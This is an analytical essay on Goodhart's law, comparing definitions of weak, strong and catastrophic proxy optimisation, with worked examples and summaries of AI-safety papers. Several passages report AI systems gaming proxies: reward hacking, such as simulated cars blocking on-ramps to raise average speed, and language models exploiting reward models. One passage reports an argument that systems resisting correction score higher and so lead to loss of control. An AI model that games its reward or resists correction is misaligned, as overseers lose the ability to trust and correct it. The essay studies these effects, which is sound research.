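Overfitting is good evidence that a goal can rise and then fall, but weaker evidence that it normally ends below its starting level, even within machine learning. Suppose a developer predicts a quantity from many independent, normally distributed measurements, each of which matters a little, and gives each measurement an adjustable weight. There are 100 training examples, with random noise whose variance is a quarter of the quantity's. The developer picks the weights that fit these examples best and, if several sets fit perfectly,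 the set whose weights are smallest overall. The table gives the average squared error, calculated from standard formulas. The last column leaves out the unpredictable noise.

| Number of weights | Error on training examples | Error on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 90 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 110 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.93 |

With 90 or 110 weights, the developer would have done better to ignore the measurements. With 200 or 1,000, the model fitted the training examples perfectly and still predicted better than no model. Full optimisation of the proxy did harm only when the number of weights was close to the number of examples. A much more flexible model did less harm, which would not be expected if greater capability always made matters worse.

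Whether further optimisation stalls or does harm can also depend on the scale used to measure the goal. Suppose that a model sorts training pictures of cats and dogs perfectly and gets 95% of new pictures right. Further training can raise its training score just by making it more confident in every answer. Its accuracy on new pictures then stays at 95%, so progress stalls by that measure. But developers often score such models by logarithmic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the model is 95% confident in every answer, its average loss on new pictures is 0.20. At 99.9999% confidence the loss is 0.69, the same as if the model gave cat and dog a 50% chance each time, and it grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%.

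The analogy also gets weaker outside machine learning because the cause of the harm is different. A model overfits because it has seen too few examples, and more examples from the same source fix this. Testing more pupils would not stop schools from teaching to the test. They do it because the school day is limited and the test leaves things out, which is the same problem the council had. Developers can also hold back some examples and stop training when performance on them drops, but a school has no comparable sample of the education it wants to give.

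"Efficiency" can also mean two different things. An organisation can get better at moving resources to the proxy, which is what harms the council's residents, or it can get more out of the same resources. If the council's budget went 5% further, spending it all on roads would give a goal value of 1.02, which would cancel the loss. If it went twice as far, the goal value would be 1.41. So efficiency makes things worse only if the first kind grows faster than the second.

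### Very capable optimisers

A small error in a proxy can make a good optimiser miss the goal completely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent with one real goal and a state that is only a means to it. The proxy gives a large reward, M, for reaching the goal, but also M/20 for each step spent at the means. After reaching the goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the whole trip, including this wait, takes 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal gives an average of only M/1,000 per step, so the agent with the highest average proxy reward stays at the means forever. If the trip took 10 steps, the average would be M/10 and the same proxy would do no harm. The outcome therefore depends on the length of the trip as well as the size of the error.

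*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a general argument about agents that maximise a reward for outcomes and know their environment well. Its central assumption is that random behaviour is fairly harmless but skilful pursuit of an arbitrary reward is disastrous. A robot with an untrained control network will probably just fall over. An extremely capable robot that maximised an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world into something no human wants.

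Designers can avoid this only if their proxy contains enough information about the true reward. The paper proves a lower limit on the number of bits:

bits ≥ D / p.

Here p is the chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring about one particular outcome, the most attainable one. D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses. The first coin lands heads with a probability equal to the lowest acceptable value, and the second with a probability roughly equal to the value of pursuing an arbitrary reward.

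The division by p arises because the designers don't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Correctly ranking one excellent outcome at the top doesn't help if that outcome turns out to be impossible, so the proxy has to identify a good choice for each set of outcomes that might be available.

The limit is sometimes small. Suppose that 1% of outcomes are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the designers require an average of 0.5, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. D is then 2.3 bits, and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. If only one outcome in a billion were worth 1, the minimum would be 1.7 megabytes. Developers already supply far more data than that, although only some of it may be informative.

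The paper uses a different estimate, which also gives a prohibitive number of bits. A single outcome for a coding agent is a complete record of everything it will observe, which might take terabytes to specify, and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. But D counts the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to write one down in full. The two numbers are similar only if safe outcomes are almost inconceivably rare, which they may be if every meaningless string of data counts as a possible outcome. But the theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives the agent no information about any other, so an agent that had learned that one meaningless record was bad would have to learn the same thing again for the next.

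A second theorem relaxes this by sorting outcomes into groups, so that an agent that knows the value of one outcome knows the value of its whole group. The paper argues that this helps little, because similar outcomes are probably attainable in the same circumstances. If a group of 10 million outcomes is attainable only as a whole, the chance that any of them is attainable is still one in a million. If each outcome were attainable independently, the chance that at least one was attainable would be more than 99.99%, and dividing by p would make almost no difference. Real environments presumably fall between these extremes, and the paper's conclusion depends heavily on where they fall.

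Goldilocks' Law, the paper's result on constrained agents, shows that low optimisation pressure can help. The agent starts from a mixture of the best policies that anyone could choose without knowing the environment or the true reward. It then maximises λ times the proxy minus the KL divergence from that mixture, so a larger λ means more pressure. While λ is small, the expected goal changes by about λ times the covariance between the proxy and the goal across the starting policies. Even a slightly informative proxy can make that covariance positive, in which case a little optimisation raises the expected goal above its starting level, even if much more would be disastrous. The theorem does not give the size of the gain, which could be tiny, or the pressure at which it runs out.

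Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can find in advance the point where optimising a proxy starts to do harm. Developers cannot write down everything they want, and training never produces a model that perfectly satisfies even the objective they did write down. Some error therefore always remains, and the tail of its distribution is as unknowable as the goal itself. The error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. Maier and colleagues conclude that, for general-purpose AI, it is a "plausible default" that further optimisation makes the true goal less well achieved. They expect this to end in loss of control, because systems that resist correction tend to score higher. They call for a limit on optimisation, either by stopping training early or by restricting what a model can represent.

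The uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it is not evidence that the error's tail is heavy. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the tail results they rely on have been proved only for specific families of distributions, but they overstate what those results require when they write that avoiding the harmful case takes an error with a thinner tail than the goal's. Stricter selection keeps helping when the goal and the error are independent and normal, even if the error's standard deviation is ten times the goal's. The expected goal is then 0.27 standard deviations above average in the top 1% by proxy value and 0.49 in the top one in a million. Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of the goal only bring the expected goal back to its starting level. It falls below that level only if something else, such as the council's shared budget, ties large proxy values to the loss of something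 people want.

The same uncertainty affects their proposed limit. If nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody knows how far before it developers should stop to be safe. Developers can still choose a cautious limit, but they would be guessing how much benefit they were giving up.

### Every proxy, or every proxy at the same pressure

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) state the most extreme form of this view as a hypothesis, without taking a position on whether it is true. The weak version of their hypothesis, Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, is that "virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme," will cause human extinction. "Weak" means that the claim applies only in the limit of extreme optimisation, so someone who thinks AI is fairly safe could accept it.

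The claim that every proxy becomes harmful at some level of pressure is much weaker than the claim that a single level of pressure makes every proxy harmful. Suppose there is an endless list of proxies, and proxy number n becomes harmful when somebody selects the best of 10ⁿ candidates. Every proxy on the list eventually does harm, but no single level of pressure makes them all harmful. Selecting the best of a million candidates, for example, makes only the first six harmful.

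Most of the arguments above support only the weaker claim. For example, the theorem about omitted attributes describes where the process ends, but not how much pressure it takes to get there. Predicting harm in practice would require knowing how the breaking point varies between proxies and how it compares with the pressure people can actually apply. Kovarik and colleagues call a claim of that kind a quantitative version of the law. Predicting harm would also require separate figures for the pressures at which the goal peaks, at which it falls below its starting level, and at which the harm becomes irreversible.

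Formal models may not be able to provide these figures. Kovarik and colleagues list features that a model needs to test the argument for extinction. The things that people care about must not be basic ingredients of the model, because the difficulty of defining them is part of the argument. It must also be possible to take apart almost anything in the environment, and some outcomes must represent extinction. The council model lacks the first feature, since the benefit of parks is simply a number in it, and so does Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. A model with all these features would probably be too complicated for anyone to find the best strategies and prove that they are best. The alternative is to experiment with increasingly powerful systems, which would add to the risk if the hypothesis is true. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that researchers might still make progress by splitting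 the question into parts that simpler models can handle.

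## Conflicting definitions of weak and strong

Researchers give the same result different names. In the exam with power-law luck, average knowledge starts at 50, peaks at 92 and falls back towards 50 as the university raises its cut-off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang called this a strong Goodhart's law in 2024. A year later, Majka and El-Mhamdi called it weak in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, although El-Mhamdi co-wrote both papers. Kwa and colleagues call it catastrophic. Under another definition from 2024, it does not count as reward hacking.

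Nobody disputes the numbers, but the disagreement is partly over what to compare the final value of 50 with. That value is well below the peak, the same as the starting level, and halfway between the worst and best possible values. The 2024 definition of "strong" does not use average knowledge.

### Five definitions

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected candidates is near zero, and strong when it is negative. They add a third label, "infinite", for cases where the expected goal falls without limit. Their abstract describes over-optimising the proxy as useless for the goal in the weak case and harmful in the strong case.

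Majka and El-Mhamdi use both the correlation and the expected goal E[G | M > m], and define four outcomes as the cut-off m rises towards its limit:

- No Goodhart: beyond some cut-off the correlation among the selected is always positive, and the expected goal tends to its highest possible value.
- Benign: the correlation tends to zero, but the expected goal still tends to its highest possible value.
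- Weak: beyond some cut-off the expected goal stays below a fixed level, which is itself below the highest possible value.
- Strong: the expected goal tends to its lowest possible value.

In their text, they describe the strong case differently, as an expected goal that decreases under optimisation, which they say matches the 2024 usage. The power-law exam is strong by that description but weak by the formal definition, because its average ends at 50, above the lowest possible value of 0. Their summary of earlier results also lists independent heavy-tailed errors as weak.

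For selection, Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" when the expected goal returns to its starting level in the limit. For training with a KL penalty, they use it more loosely, to mean that some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with no gain in the goal. They acknowledge that training might find other high-scoring policies, and they think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both grow, which could let the goal grow too.

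Karwowski and colleagues compare the final goal with its peak, using the normalised drop height. (The published formula subtracts the peak from the final score, which can never give a positive number. They count positive drops, so they must mean the reverse.)

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare the final goal with what a chosen reference policy achieves. They wanted a definition of reward hacking that would exclude two kinds of case. Training a system on the exact opposite of the true reward makes the true reward fall, but nobody would call that reward a proxy. And a system that ends up mediocre has not obviously hacked anything, so the definition needs a threshold. Their definition therefore has two parts:

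- A reward function counts as a proxy only if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward, measured over the states and actions that the reference policy visits.
- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. If a policy with the highest possible proxy reward does so, the proxy is hackable.

They chose this threshold because a designer whose optimised system falls below it may be better off using the reference policy. In one of their examples, a few autonomous cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary human driving. The policy trained on average speed blocks the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars behind wait indefinitely.

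### The same four cases under every definition

The table applies all five definitions to selection under four pairs of goal and error. The uniform goal runs from 0 to 1, the exponential error has a mean of 0.1, and the power-law error is the one from the exam example, with β = 4 and a minimum of 0.1. The error is independent of the goal in every column except the last, which shows Majka and El-Mhamdi's example in which large errors come from low goal values, with β = 4 and η = 1. A randomly chosen candidate stands in for the reference policy.

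| | Normal goal, normal error | Uniform goal, exponential error | Uniform goal, power-law error | Exponential goal, dependent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Peak | none | 0.90 | 0.92 | 3.6 |
| Limit under extreme selection | grows without limit | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Correlation among the selected | positive, tends to 0 | exactly 0 | negative, tends to 0 | negative, tends to −0.35 |
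| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | very weak | weak | strong | strong |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi | benign | weak | weak | strong |
| Kwa and colleagues: catastrophic? | no | no | yes | yes, and worse |
| Karwowski and colleagues: drop from peak | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 3.6 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues: reward hacking? | no | no | no | yes |

Two entries go beyond the original definitions. Karwowski and colleagues define the drop for policies and rescale it using the best and worst policies. An exponential goal has no best value, so the 3.6 is in the goal's own units. Kwa and colleagues prove their result on selection only for independent errors. The dependent case still fits their verbal description, "no better than not optimizing at all", because it ends below the starting level.

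The definitions agree that the last column is bad and nearly agree that the first is harmless. They differ on the power-law column, where selection first produces a large gain and then erases all of it.

### Why the correlation misleads

Raising a cut-off removes the candidates who only just passed. The expected goal therefore falls if those candidates are better than the average of everyone selected, and rises if they are worse. The correlation instead depends on the whole selected group, including how far the top scorers overshoot. In the power-law exam, the two measures move in ways that are hard to reconcile with the words "useless" and "harmful":

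| Cut-off (marks) | Average knowledge of those admitted | Correlation of score and knowledge among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.96 |
| 110 | 92 | −0.30 |
| 200 | 67 | −0.11 |
| 1,000 | 53 | −0.02 |

Of the cut-offs shown, 110 marks gives the most negative correlation, even though the university's result there is close to the best it can get. By 1,000 marks, selection has lost nearly all its benefit and the correlation is almost zero. Someone judging the exam by the correlation would think that a strong Goodhart effect had become a weak one. The 2024 definition does not give a single answer in the limit either, because a negative correlation that tends to zero counts as both weak and strong.

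The correlation can also be near zero while the goal grows without limit, as in the normal case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang chose the qualifier "very" because the correlation falls so slowly, so it does not indicate whether the goal keeps growing. Majka and El-Mhamdi introduced "benign" to make that distinction.

The heaviest-tailed errors, power laws with β of 3 or less, have infinite variance, so their correlation with any other variable is undefined. The expected goal of the university's students would still rise and then fall back to 50.

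### Overlaps in the 2025 definitions

The definitions based on the expected goal avoid these problems, but they overlap. If the expected goal tends to its lowest possible value, it eventually stays below some level short of the maximum, so every strong case also meets the definition of weak. The simplest fix is to reserve "weak" for cases that are not strong.

The definitions of "no Goodhart" and "benign" also overlap. Independent normal variables satisfy both, because the correlation among the selected is positive at every cut-off but tends to zero, while the goal tends to infinity. Majka and El-Mhamdi clearly intend this case to be benign. They could exclude it from "no Goodhart" by requiring the correlation to stay above some positive number. A goal with a heavier power-law tail than the error would still count as "no Goodhart", since its correlation tends to 1.

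Even with those repairs, "weak" would cover very different results:

- A normal goal with an independent exponential error, whose mean is a quarter of the goal's standard deviation, levels off at four standard deviations above average. Only about one candidate in 30,000 is that good. The case is weak because a normal goal has no maximum and the expected goal stops rising.
- The power-law exam ends where a lottery would.
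- The exam with the leaked paper ends at 20, far below a lottery. It is still only weak, because a student could in principle know nothing.

In the first of these cases, the proxy is well worth using at any pressure, but in the leaked-paper exam, strong selection does serious harm. The formal definition of "strong" doesn't capture this difference because it compares the result with the worst possible value, which has little to do with what people would have had without the proxy. If the goal has no lowest value, only an infinite loss counts as strong.

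### Why "catastrophic"

One reader of Thomas and Kwa's posts objected to calling a return to the starting level "catastrophic". The reader would reserve the word for results much worse than average, and worried that an AI company might take the theorem as proof that the worst case is harmless.

Kwa replied that "catastrophic" echoes the standard machine learning term "catastrophic forgetting" and does not refer to a global catastrophe. A neural network that learns one task and then trains on another can end up no better at the first than an untrained network, though not much worse either. Similarly, extreme selection loses everything that moderate selection gained. Kwa added that the theorem could not have described a worse outcome, because independent errors cannot push the goal any lower.

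He also argued that a return to the starting level may be bad in itself. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then use human feedback to make it behave as people want. If the feedback achieves nothing, the model is no better aligned than before. For a system capable enough to reshape the world, the starting point might be a world in a random state, which would be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense.

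This reply is convincing about what the starting level can mean, but it weakens the comparison with forgetting. In the theorem, the starting level is the average over the candidates available for selection. A return to that average loses only the gains if the candidates are harmless, but if most of them are dangerous, even the peak may be unacceptable. The theorem is the same in both cases, so the label "catastrophic" does not distinguish them.

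### Other uses of "weak" and "strong"

Kovarik and colleagues call one version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law "weak" because it asserts less, but the predicted outcome is still human extinction.

Thomas and Kwa use "weak Goodhart" for another effect, in which the candidate with the highest proxy is usually not the one with the highest goal, though its goal is still very high. Suppose the goal and the error are normal and independent, and the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9. Among a million candidates, the highest goal is about 4.9 standard deviations above average, while the goal of the candidate with the highest proxy averages 4.4. Picking by proxy loses about half a standard deviation, but more optimisation pressure still improves the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi would call this benign.

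In the popular sense, a Goodhart effect is strong when the goal ends up worse than if nobody had optimised the proxy. None of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong cases with independent errors meets that definition. A reader who confused the two senses would wrongly conclude that heavy-tailed noise alone can make selection worse than choosing at random.

### When to stop and whether to start

Choosing how far to optimise a proxy requires finding the peak. The drop height can be measured only after optimisation has gone too far, but a university can test its cut-off by comparing the students who just meet it with everyone admitted. At a cut-off of 120 marks in the power-law exam, students who score exactly 120 have an average knowledge of 91, while all admitted students average 86. The university should therefore lower the cut-off, which would raise the average. If the two averages were equal, the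 cut-off would be at a peak or on a plateau. The test requires accurate measurements of knowledge for a sample of students, but no assumptions about the tail. It finds only the nearest peak, which may not be the highest.

The correlation within the selected group is relevant to the narrower question of whether to use the same score again to choose among its members. If the university wants to give scholarships to some of its admitted students, a negative correlation means that the top scorers are a poor choice.

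Laidlaw and colleagues use the right comparison for deciding whether to use a proxy at all, but they judge a proxy hackable by its result under full optimisation pressure. Their own experiments show that a hackable proxy can still be worth optimising gently. They trained policies on a proxy alone, and on the same proxy with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs in each of four simulated environments. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

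| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with the best penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.3 | −29.6 | −10.2 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes in a small grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all four environments the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy, and the proxy with a penalty did better. The third column makes the method look better than it would in practice, because it shows the best result from several kinds and strengths of penalty, chosen using the true reward, which developers normally cannot see.

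Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the true reward that depends on the correlation r under the reference policy. The same proof works for selection. Write ΔG and ΔM for the gains in the average goal and proxy over a lottery, each in standard deviations. Then

ΔG ≥ (1/r)·[ΔM − √((1 − r²)(1/α − 1))].

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the goal and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. Keeping a fraction α of the candidates can raise the remainder's average by at most the square-root term, so any further gain in the proxy must come from the part that follows the goal.

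If the scores are normally distributed and the correlation r is 0.9, selecting the top 10% is guaranteed to beat a lottery by at least half a standard deviation of the goal, however heavy the tail of the error and however the error depends on the goal. Beating a lottery at all is guaranteed only down to about the top 4%, or about the top 0.2% if the correlation is 0.99. Stricter selection may still help, but the correlation alone cannot rule out a result worse than a lottery.

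## Which of the four Goodhart categories stall and which do harm

Labels such as "weak" and "strong" describe what happens to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant instead sort Goodhart effects by cause, expanding on an earlier discussion by Garrabrant. Basketball provides an example of each of their four categories:

- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy also selects for error. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest candidates are usually not the best players.
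- Causal: somebody raises the proxy by a route that does not affect the goal. A person who wants to be taller notices that tall people are good at basketball and starts practising.
- Extremal: the proxy reaches values at which its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.
- Adversarial: another agent with different aims exploits the proxy. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

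Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between the proxy and the goal to collapse. Their definition doesn't specify what happens to the goal, so each category needs a further condition to determine whether optimisation stalls or does harm.

### Regressional: selecting for error

In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. Stricter selection then keeps raising the goal, though by less than it raises the proxy. They call this effect unavoidable, because every inexact proxy contains some error to select for. If the error is independent of the goal but not normally distributed, the goal can stall or return to its starting level, but can't end below that level.

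*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which reports experiments on language models, gives conditions under which regressional effects alone never reduce the goal. The goal must be normally distributed, and the error must be independent of the goal and either normally distributed or confined to a narrow band around its average. The expected goal then rises almost linearly with the proxy. In the experiments the goal rose and then fell, so the paper concludes that a different kind of noise or another Goodhart category must be involved.

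The band has to be narrow only in comparison with the spread of the goal. For a normal goal and any independent error, the expected goal at a given proxy value changes with the proxy at the rate

1 − Var(ξ | M)/Var(G).

An error that stays within δ of its average has a variance of at most δ², so the goal keeps rising as long as δ is smaller than the goal's standard deviation.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an example with a much wider band. The goal is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. A candidate with a proxy of 8 almost certainly has a goal of −2, and one with a proxy of −8 almost certainly has a goal of 2, so the worse candidate gets the higher score. The top half by proxy are the candidates whose scores are 10 too high, and their average goal is 0, the same as if they had been chosen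 at random.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest ranking candidates by a Bayes estimate, the expected goal given the proxy. In this example, that removes nearly all the noise. The top half by the estimate have an average goal of 0.80, and the top tenth have 1.75, compared with 1.40 for the top tenth by the raw proxy. Demski and Garrabrant warn that such estimates are often too hard to compute and are only as good as the assumptions behind them.

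*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the regressional category is not Goodhart's law at all. If a seven-foot basketball player is still better on average than one who is 6 feet 3, height was an imperfect measure before selection and is no worse afterwards. The objection is fair when the noise is normal, but not when it follows a power law, because the average value of the goal then falls as selection gets stricter.

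### Causal: acting on the proxy

Selection chooses among candidates as they are, whereas an intervention changes them. Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Carrying more umbrellas doesn't affect the weather, so the goal stays at its starting level rather than rising and then falling. Any harm must come from what the action uses up or from its side effects, such as the time someone spends practising basketball to become taller.

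Manheim and Garrabrant describe three places where a regulator (their term for whoever is optimising) can intervene:

- On a shared cause of the goal and the proxy. Suppose that each is the sum of the shared cause and its own separate noise, and that all three parts are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation is 0.5, and the top 1% by proxy have an average goal of 1.9. If the regulator sets the shared cause to 3 for everyone, the average goal rises to 3 and the correlation falls to 0. The relationship has collapsed completely, yet the goal is higher than selecting the top 1% made it.
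- On an intermediary between them. Illness causes pain, and pain causes complaints. A clinic that wants healthier patients and counts complaints can hand out painkillers, which reduce the complaints and leave the illness as it was.
- On the proxy itself. A teacher who alters grades does not change what the pupils have learned. But if the teacher makes all the grades meaningless, a university that relies on them might as well hold a lottery.

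An intervention can also weaken the proxy when the regulator understands the causes correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a regulator who uses a model of wind speed to decide where to build windmills. Many windmills in one area slow the wind, and the model no longer applies. Total power can still rise while each new windmill adds less, and it falls only when a new windmill reduces its neighbours' output by more than it produces.

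Side effects can be much worse than this. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* argues that getting the causes slightly wrong is sometimes disastrous, and that the damage may become obvious only after a long delay. It alludes to the killing of birds in China to reduce pests, which it links to mass starvation. Birds eat grain, but they also eat the insects that destroy it, so killing them harmed the crops it was meant to protect.

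Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi report in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that a model trained without regard to causal structure can become misaligned with the goal. They distinguish three causal structures, including one with a hidden shared cause. Misalignment here could mean either that progress on the goal stalls or that optimisation does harm.

A regulator can misunderstand the causes while only selecting among outcomes, without intervening. Manheim and Garrabrant list three such mistakes: overlooking a shared cause, an intermediary or an additional cause of the proxy. They classify the results as regressional or extremal, so the rules for those categories apply. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives an example in which informative answers tend to be long and the proxy learns to reward length. Selecting on this proxy produces longer answers that are no better, and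 according to the paper, the curves should look the same as they would with regressional noise.

### Extremal: leaving the ordinary range

The extremal category covers most of what worried readers of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, who objected that proxies behave differently in unfamiliar situations.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two kinds. In a change of regime, a different relationship applies once the proxy passes some boundary a:

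G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a.

If x and y are constants, the goal jumps once at the boundary and then rises with the proxy again. With x = 0, y = −30 and a = 100, the goal is 100 at a proxy of 100, 71 at 101, and 101 at 131, so pushing harder eventually makes up the loss. The harm lasts only if the goal stops rising with the proxy beyond the boundary. If y is greater than x, crossing the boundary raises the goal. In one of the paper's examples, instruments read too low in very strong winds, so someone looking for windy sites would find even more wind than the readings suggested.

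The other kind is an oversimplified model, in which somebody fits a simple formula to a limited range of cases. Suppose a farmer has tried up to 10 units of fertiliser and found that each unit adds about one unit of yield. The proxy is the extra yield this rule predicts, and the goal is the actual extra yield. The table shows two possibilities, one where the yield levels off and one where too much fertiliser poisons the soil.

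| Predicted extra yield | Actual, if it levels off | Actual, if excess does damage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 67 | 50 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 300 | 120 | −150 |

The columns come from 200x/(200 + x) and x − x²/200. The first approaches a ceiling of 200, while the second peaks at 50 and then falls without limit. They differ by only about 0.02 when x is 10, so the farmer could not distinguish them from experience.

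Demski and Garrabrant compare this to the difference between interpolation, which estimates values within the observed range, and extrapolation, which goes beyond it. A proxy may show no sign of failing under weak optimisation, but stronger optimisation can abruptly move it into a region where it behaves quite differently. They doubt that a good prior (a probability distribution representing beliefs held in advance) solves this problem, because optimisers look for the proposals that seem best under that prior, including its mistakes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example of unlimited loss is similar, because its proxy correlates almost perfectly with the goal over the whole population but fails in the far tail.

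A limit on what is possible can also make the expected goal fall as the proxy rises. Suppose the goal and proxy are normal with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.9, but no candidate's pair of values can be further than 5 from the origin on a graph. The expected goal is 2.7 at a proxy of 3 and peaks at about 3.0 near a proxy of 3.6. It then falls to 2.1 at a proxy of 4.5 and returns to the mean of 0 at 5, where the limit allows no other value. Only about one candidate in 18,000 has a proxy above 3.6, so a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none.

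The relationship can also change in the goal's favour. *The reverse Goodhart problem* considers people who optimise a cautious proxy that gives less weight to each further gain in their goal. For example, the proxy 20√G − 100 closely matches the goal G when G is near 100, but when the proxy reaches 500, G is 900. The post concludes that people who expect harm must be assuming something particular about human values. One commenter calls the example cheating, because the proxy is a function of the goal that people supposedly cannot measure.

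*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* suggests that extremal effects were probably the main reason the goal fell in its experiments. For example, length may indicate quality in ordinary answers, but beyond some point longer answers stop being better. This explanation is an interpretation of the curves, and the paper does not test it separately. Heavy-tailed independent noise could also make the goal rise and then fall.

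Quantilisation is one way to limit the loss without knowing where the relationship between proxy and goal changes. According to Demski and Garrabrant, it starts from a set of options that people trust, in which the average size of the proxy's error is at most c. The quantiliser picks at random from the fraction α of these options that score highest on the proxy. Even if all the error is in that fraction, the proxy overstates the goal there by at most c/α on average.

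Suppose the cheats in the leaked-paper exam have a knowledge of 20 but all score 120, while everyone else's score equals their knowledge. The error is 100 marks for one applicant in 200, so c is 0.5. The overstatement is therefore at most 5 marks for the top 10% and 50 for the top 1%. It reaches both limits here because the only applicants with errors have the highest scores.

Demski and Garrabrant question where this method's trusted sets of options would come from and how anyone would estimate c. They add that reducing α appears to improve results while increasing the risk, until the method fails, possibly without warning.

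### Adversarial: another agent exploits the proxy

One of Manheim and Garrabrant's models is named after Campbell's law, which says that the more a social indicator matters for decisions, the more people corrupt it. The regulator's proxy is its goal plus an error X. An agent who knows this moves first and keeps candidates for which its own goal multiplied by X is high. When the regulator then selects for a high proxy, it favours a large X and so unintentionally favours the agent's goal.

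The regulator's loss depends on the agent's goal. In a simplified version of the model, X is 3 or −3 with equal probability, and each side's goal is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent removes the half of the candidates for which its own goal times X is negative. The table gives the average value of the regulator's goal after the regulator makes its own selection.

| What the agent wants | Regulator keeps the top half | Regulator keeps the top 10% |
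|---|---|---|
| No agent | 0.01 | 1.40 |
| Something unrelated | 0.01 | 1.40 |
| The same as the regulator | 0.80 | 1.75 |
| The opposite | −0.78 | −0.13 |

An agent with an unrelated goal raises that goal from 0 to 0.80 without making the regulator worse off, because the error is still independent of what the regulator wants. If the agent wants the opposite of what the regulator wants, the candidates with high errors have low values of the regulator's goal, and the regulator would do better to choose at random.

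In Manheim and Garrabrant's other main case, the regulator creates the problem by offering an incentive. They call this a "cobra effect", after the possibly untrue story that a British reward for dead snakes in colonial India left the country with more cobras than before. In the story, paying for snakes that people farmed to collect the reward would by itself only have wasted money, but those snakes added to the cobra population, leaving the government further from its goal than when it started.

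Incentives can also make agents do what the regulator hoped for. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) describes research on people who face a classifier and can truly improve, which changes both what the classifier observes and their actual qualities. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) compares improvement with manipulation. An agent improves only if doing so raises its chance of passing, relative to manipulation, by more than the extra cost.

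Suppose that passing is worth 1 to a student. Studying gives an 80% chance of passing but takes effort that the student values at 0.5, while cheating gives a 60% chance and takes effort valued at 0.2. Cheating is then worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and studying 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the student cheats. If better supervision cuts a cheat's chance of passing to 40%, cheating is worth only 0.2 and the student studies. The student's aims are the same in both cases, but the student raises the goal only under the better supervision.

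Formal results and experiments add little to our understanding of this category. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* leaves malicious players for future work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judges its models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warns that its trends might not continue once models can.

### How far the category predicts the outcome

The table separates the outcomes that the sources describe from those that follow by inference from the models above.

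| Category | Outcomes the sources describe | Outcomes inferred | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Rise with normal error; with other independent errors, also a stall or a return to the starting level | Loss below the starting level if the error depends on the goal | The tail of the error and its dependence on the goal |
| Causal | No change in the goal; a decline when the intervention is too extreme; occasionally severe harm | A rise if the action improves a shared cause | What the action itself does to the goal, including its costs and side effects |
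| Extremal | A weaker relationship, a fall or unlimited loss; sometimes a goal better than the proxy suggests | Any of the four curves | How the goal and proxy are related outside the observed range |
| Adversarial | A loss below the starting level; real improvement if agents choose it | No effect, if the agent's aims are unrelated to the goal | What the agent wants and what each way of raising the proxy costs it |

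Only the regressional category comes close to ruling out harm, and only when the error is independent of the goal, which its verbal definition does not require. For example, students who buy a leaked exam paper have large errors in their scores, and selecting for high scores selects for those errors.

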